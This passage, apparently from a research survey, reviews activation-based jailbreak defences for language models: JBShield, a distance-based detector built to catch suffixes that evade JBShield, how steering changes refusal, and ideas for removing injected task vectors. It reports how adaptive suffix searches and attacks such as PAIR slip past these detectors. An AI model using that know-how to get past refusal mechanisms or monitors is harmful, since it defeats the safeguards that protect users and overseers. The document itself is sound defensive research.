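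JBShield is a defence that reads two signals from the activations at a prompt's last token. One measures whether the prompt seems harmful, and the other whether it resembles a known kind of jailbreak. JBShield flags a prompt only if both signals are high. It can then strengthen the harm signal and weaken the jailbreak signal to restore refusal. The JBShield paper reports an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, including for suffixes found by a search that took the defence into account.

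Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, repeated the test on Llama-3-8B with a better-designed search for suffixes that suppress refusal and keep the harm signal low. The jailbreak signal stayed high for every suffix, but JBShield acts only when it detects both signals. Attack success reached 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the version that steers the model. These rates seem to count only requests for which the search produced a suffix, 88 out of 100 in the strongest case. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples did not fix the problem.

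The attacks made the model's activations inconsistent between layers. At the layer that the search targeted, the activations were close to neutral along the refusal direction, between the usual values for harmless and harmful prompts. In a later layer, they moved back towards the harmful side. Ordinary harmless and harmful prompts did not show this inconsistency.

Derya and Sunar built a new detector around it. For each prompt, it takes the cosine similarity with the refusal direction in three layers and at the last five tokens, which gives a list $f$ of 15 numbers. It then measures how far this list lies from the typical harmless prompt and from the typical openly harmful one, using the Mahalanobis distance

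$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average list for one kind of prompt and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in the list vary together. If the list had only one number, the distance would be how many standard deviations the prompt is from the average. The detector flags a prompt if both distances are too large, since the prompt then resembles neither kind. Calibrating the detector doesn't require examples of jailbreaks.

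With a threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the detector caught all 164 attacks that had been made to evade JBShield. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 81.1%. The researchers then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked, and the best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps. Suppressing refusal was still easy, but it moved the 15 numbers away from their normal values.

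This is a much better result than JBShield's, but the detector has gaps that have nothing to do with an informed attacker:

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Detected by JBShield | Detected by the new detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG suffixes | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Suffixes made to evade JBShield | About 0% | 100% |

PAIR's fluent prompts produce internal representations much like those of harmless prompts. JBShield also had an advantage on the standard attacks because it was calibrated on examples of each.

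The 7% figure comes from one model and a search designed by the defence's developers, so a different attacker might do better. Derya and Sunar point out that earlier attacks have defeated similar distance-based detectors when the attacker could alter the model's input vectors directly, but they did not test their own detector against such an attacker. Their explanation for the detector's strength also assumes that jailbreaks must suppress the refusal direction. But *HARC* found that PAIR can succeed without lowering the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, which may partly explain why the detector often misses it.

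The example also suggests a possible weakness in hijacking suppression. The defence selects vectors by attention weight alone, but dominance accounts for only part of the variation in how universal a suffix is. Suffixes that depend less on a few very high attention weights might therefore evade it. Finding out whether a search could find enough of them would require running the search with the defence switched on.

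### Side effects and uneven results

Steering can change refusal by accident, even without an attacker. When Li and colleagues steered models towards various traits, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait. Steering towards openness or sycophancy generally made jailbreaks easier, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them harder.

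Without a jailbreak, the change was typically less than 15 points. A developer who tested a steered model only on plain harmful requests could therefore miss most of the effect. Larger models were also more sensitive. The same degree of alignment with the refusal direction changed attack success about five times as much in Qwen2.5-32B as in Llama 2 7B.

The trade-off also affects harmless requests. Qwen models refused more of them when steered with a vector that pointed along the refusal direction, and fewer when the vector pointed against it. Any defence that simply strengthens refusal should have the same problem. The reported tests of head competition steering covered general ability and instruction following, but not how often the steered models refused harmless requests.

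Removing the refusal component from a steering vector reduced the accidental change in attack success by only 11 to 25% on average, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest the effect may be small because refusal involves several directions, of which they removed one, or because later layers recreate the component from the rest of the vector.

Steering also works better on some prompts than on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this in Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. A vector can have the intended effect on average but no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. A steering defence with an average attack success rate of 10% could therefore still make refusal less likely on some group of requests.

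These steering vectors are averages of the differences between pairs of activations. Braun found that a vector works more consistently when those differences point in similar directions, and also when the two kinds of activation are well separated along the vector. Both conditions can be checked before the vector is used. When neither holds, a single direction is probably a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

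### Removing an injected task

None of the defences above detects a task that the suffix might have set. Hijacking suppression weakens whatever draws the most attention, head competition steering favours refusal, and V-Steer requires someone to mark the text to suppress. If the task view is right about some suffixes, a more precise defence would identify and remove the task vector that the suffix injects, leaving the user's request intact.

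The hardest step would be to estimate that vector from a single prompt. Researchers can compare a request with and without its suffix, but a defender sees only the complete message. The defender could run the message several times, leaving out a different stretch near the end each time, and look for a stretch whose removal has an unusually large effect on the activations at the template tokens. This would multiply the computation needed. It would also flag many ordinary prompts, since people often put an instruction such as "answer in German" at the end.

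Another option is to collect vectors from known suffixes and compare new prompts with them. Braun's measures could show which vectors are worth using. If a suffix changes the activations in different directions on different requests, its average vector will represent none of those changes well. But Nadaf found that geometric similarity poorly predicts whether two task vectors do the same thing, so a new suffix could induce the same task as a known one even if its vector resembles none in the collection.

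The activations may also not show where a task came from, since a meaningless suffix can closely imitate a steering vector for answering in German. A defence that removed every task it detected near the end of a message would also remove legitimate requests for a language, format or level of detail.

A safer rule would be to intervene only when the activations at the request's own tokens indicate that the request is harmful, since a suffix can't change those activations. This would leave most harmless prompts unaffected, but adversarial text placed before the request could still alter the activations, and a disguised request might never trigger the intervention.

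The projection that Arditi and colleagues used on the refusal direction might be enough to remove the injected task vector. The damage to other tasks depends on how much their vectors overlap with the removed one. If the vector for writing numbered steps has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the injected vector, the projection removes the shared component and leaves 80% of the original length, so the model might follow requests for numbered steps less reliably. If the injected task is "answer the user's question", the overlap with ordinary helpfulness could be much larger.

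Removing the added task might also fail to restore refusal. In the earlier two-axis example, removing the task that suffix B adds leaves the refusal value at 1, below the threshold of 3, so the model still would not refuse. The defence would work only if the task itself causes the loss of refusal, for example by suppressing it in later layers. Otherwise a developer would also have to strengthen refusal directly, which could make the model refuse more harmless requests.

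A fair test of steering as a defence would need to count harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests and failures to follow harmless instructions, particularly instructions about format at the end of a message. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of any benefit comes from simply disturbing the model. The test would also need new suffixes found with the defence switched on, since an attacker who knew which task the defence removes could search for a suffix that sets a different one.
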